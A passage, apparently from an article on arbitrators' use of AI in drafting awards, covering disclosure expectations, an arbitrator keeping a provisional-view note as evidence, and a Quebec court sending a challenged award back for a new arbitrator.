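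Parties therefore do better to ask about AI at the start than to search the award for odd paragraphs afterwards. In its guidance, the American Arbitration Association already expects arbitrators to disclose the tools they use, according to Bloomberg Government. An arbitrator who records a provisional view before opening the draft, as suggested earlier, could also agree to show that note to a court if somebody challenges the award, which would give the losing party better evidence than ChatGPT's opinion.

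Even a party that wins its challenge gets only another hearing. The Quebec court ordered the two sides to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days. More than eight months after the award, they still had to argue about whether the clinic had missed its 90-day deadline.
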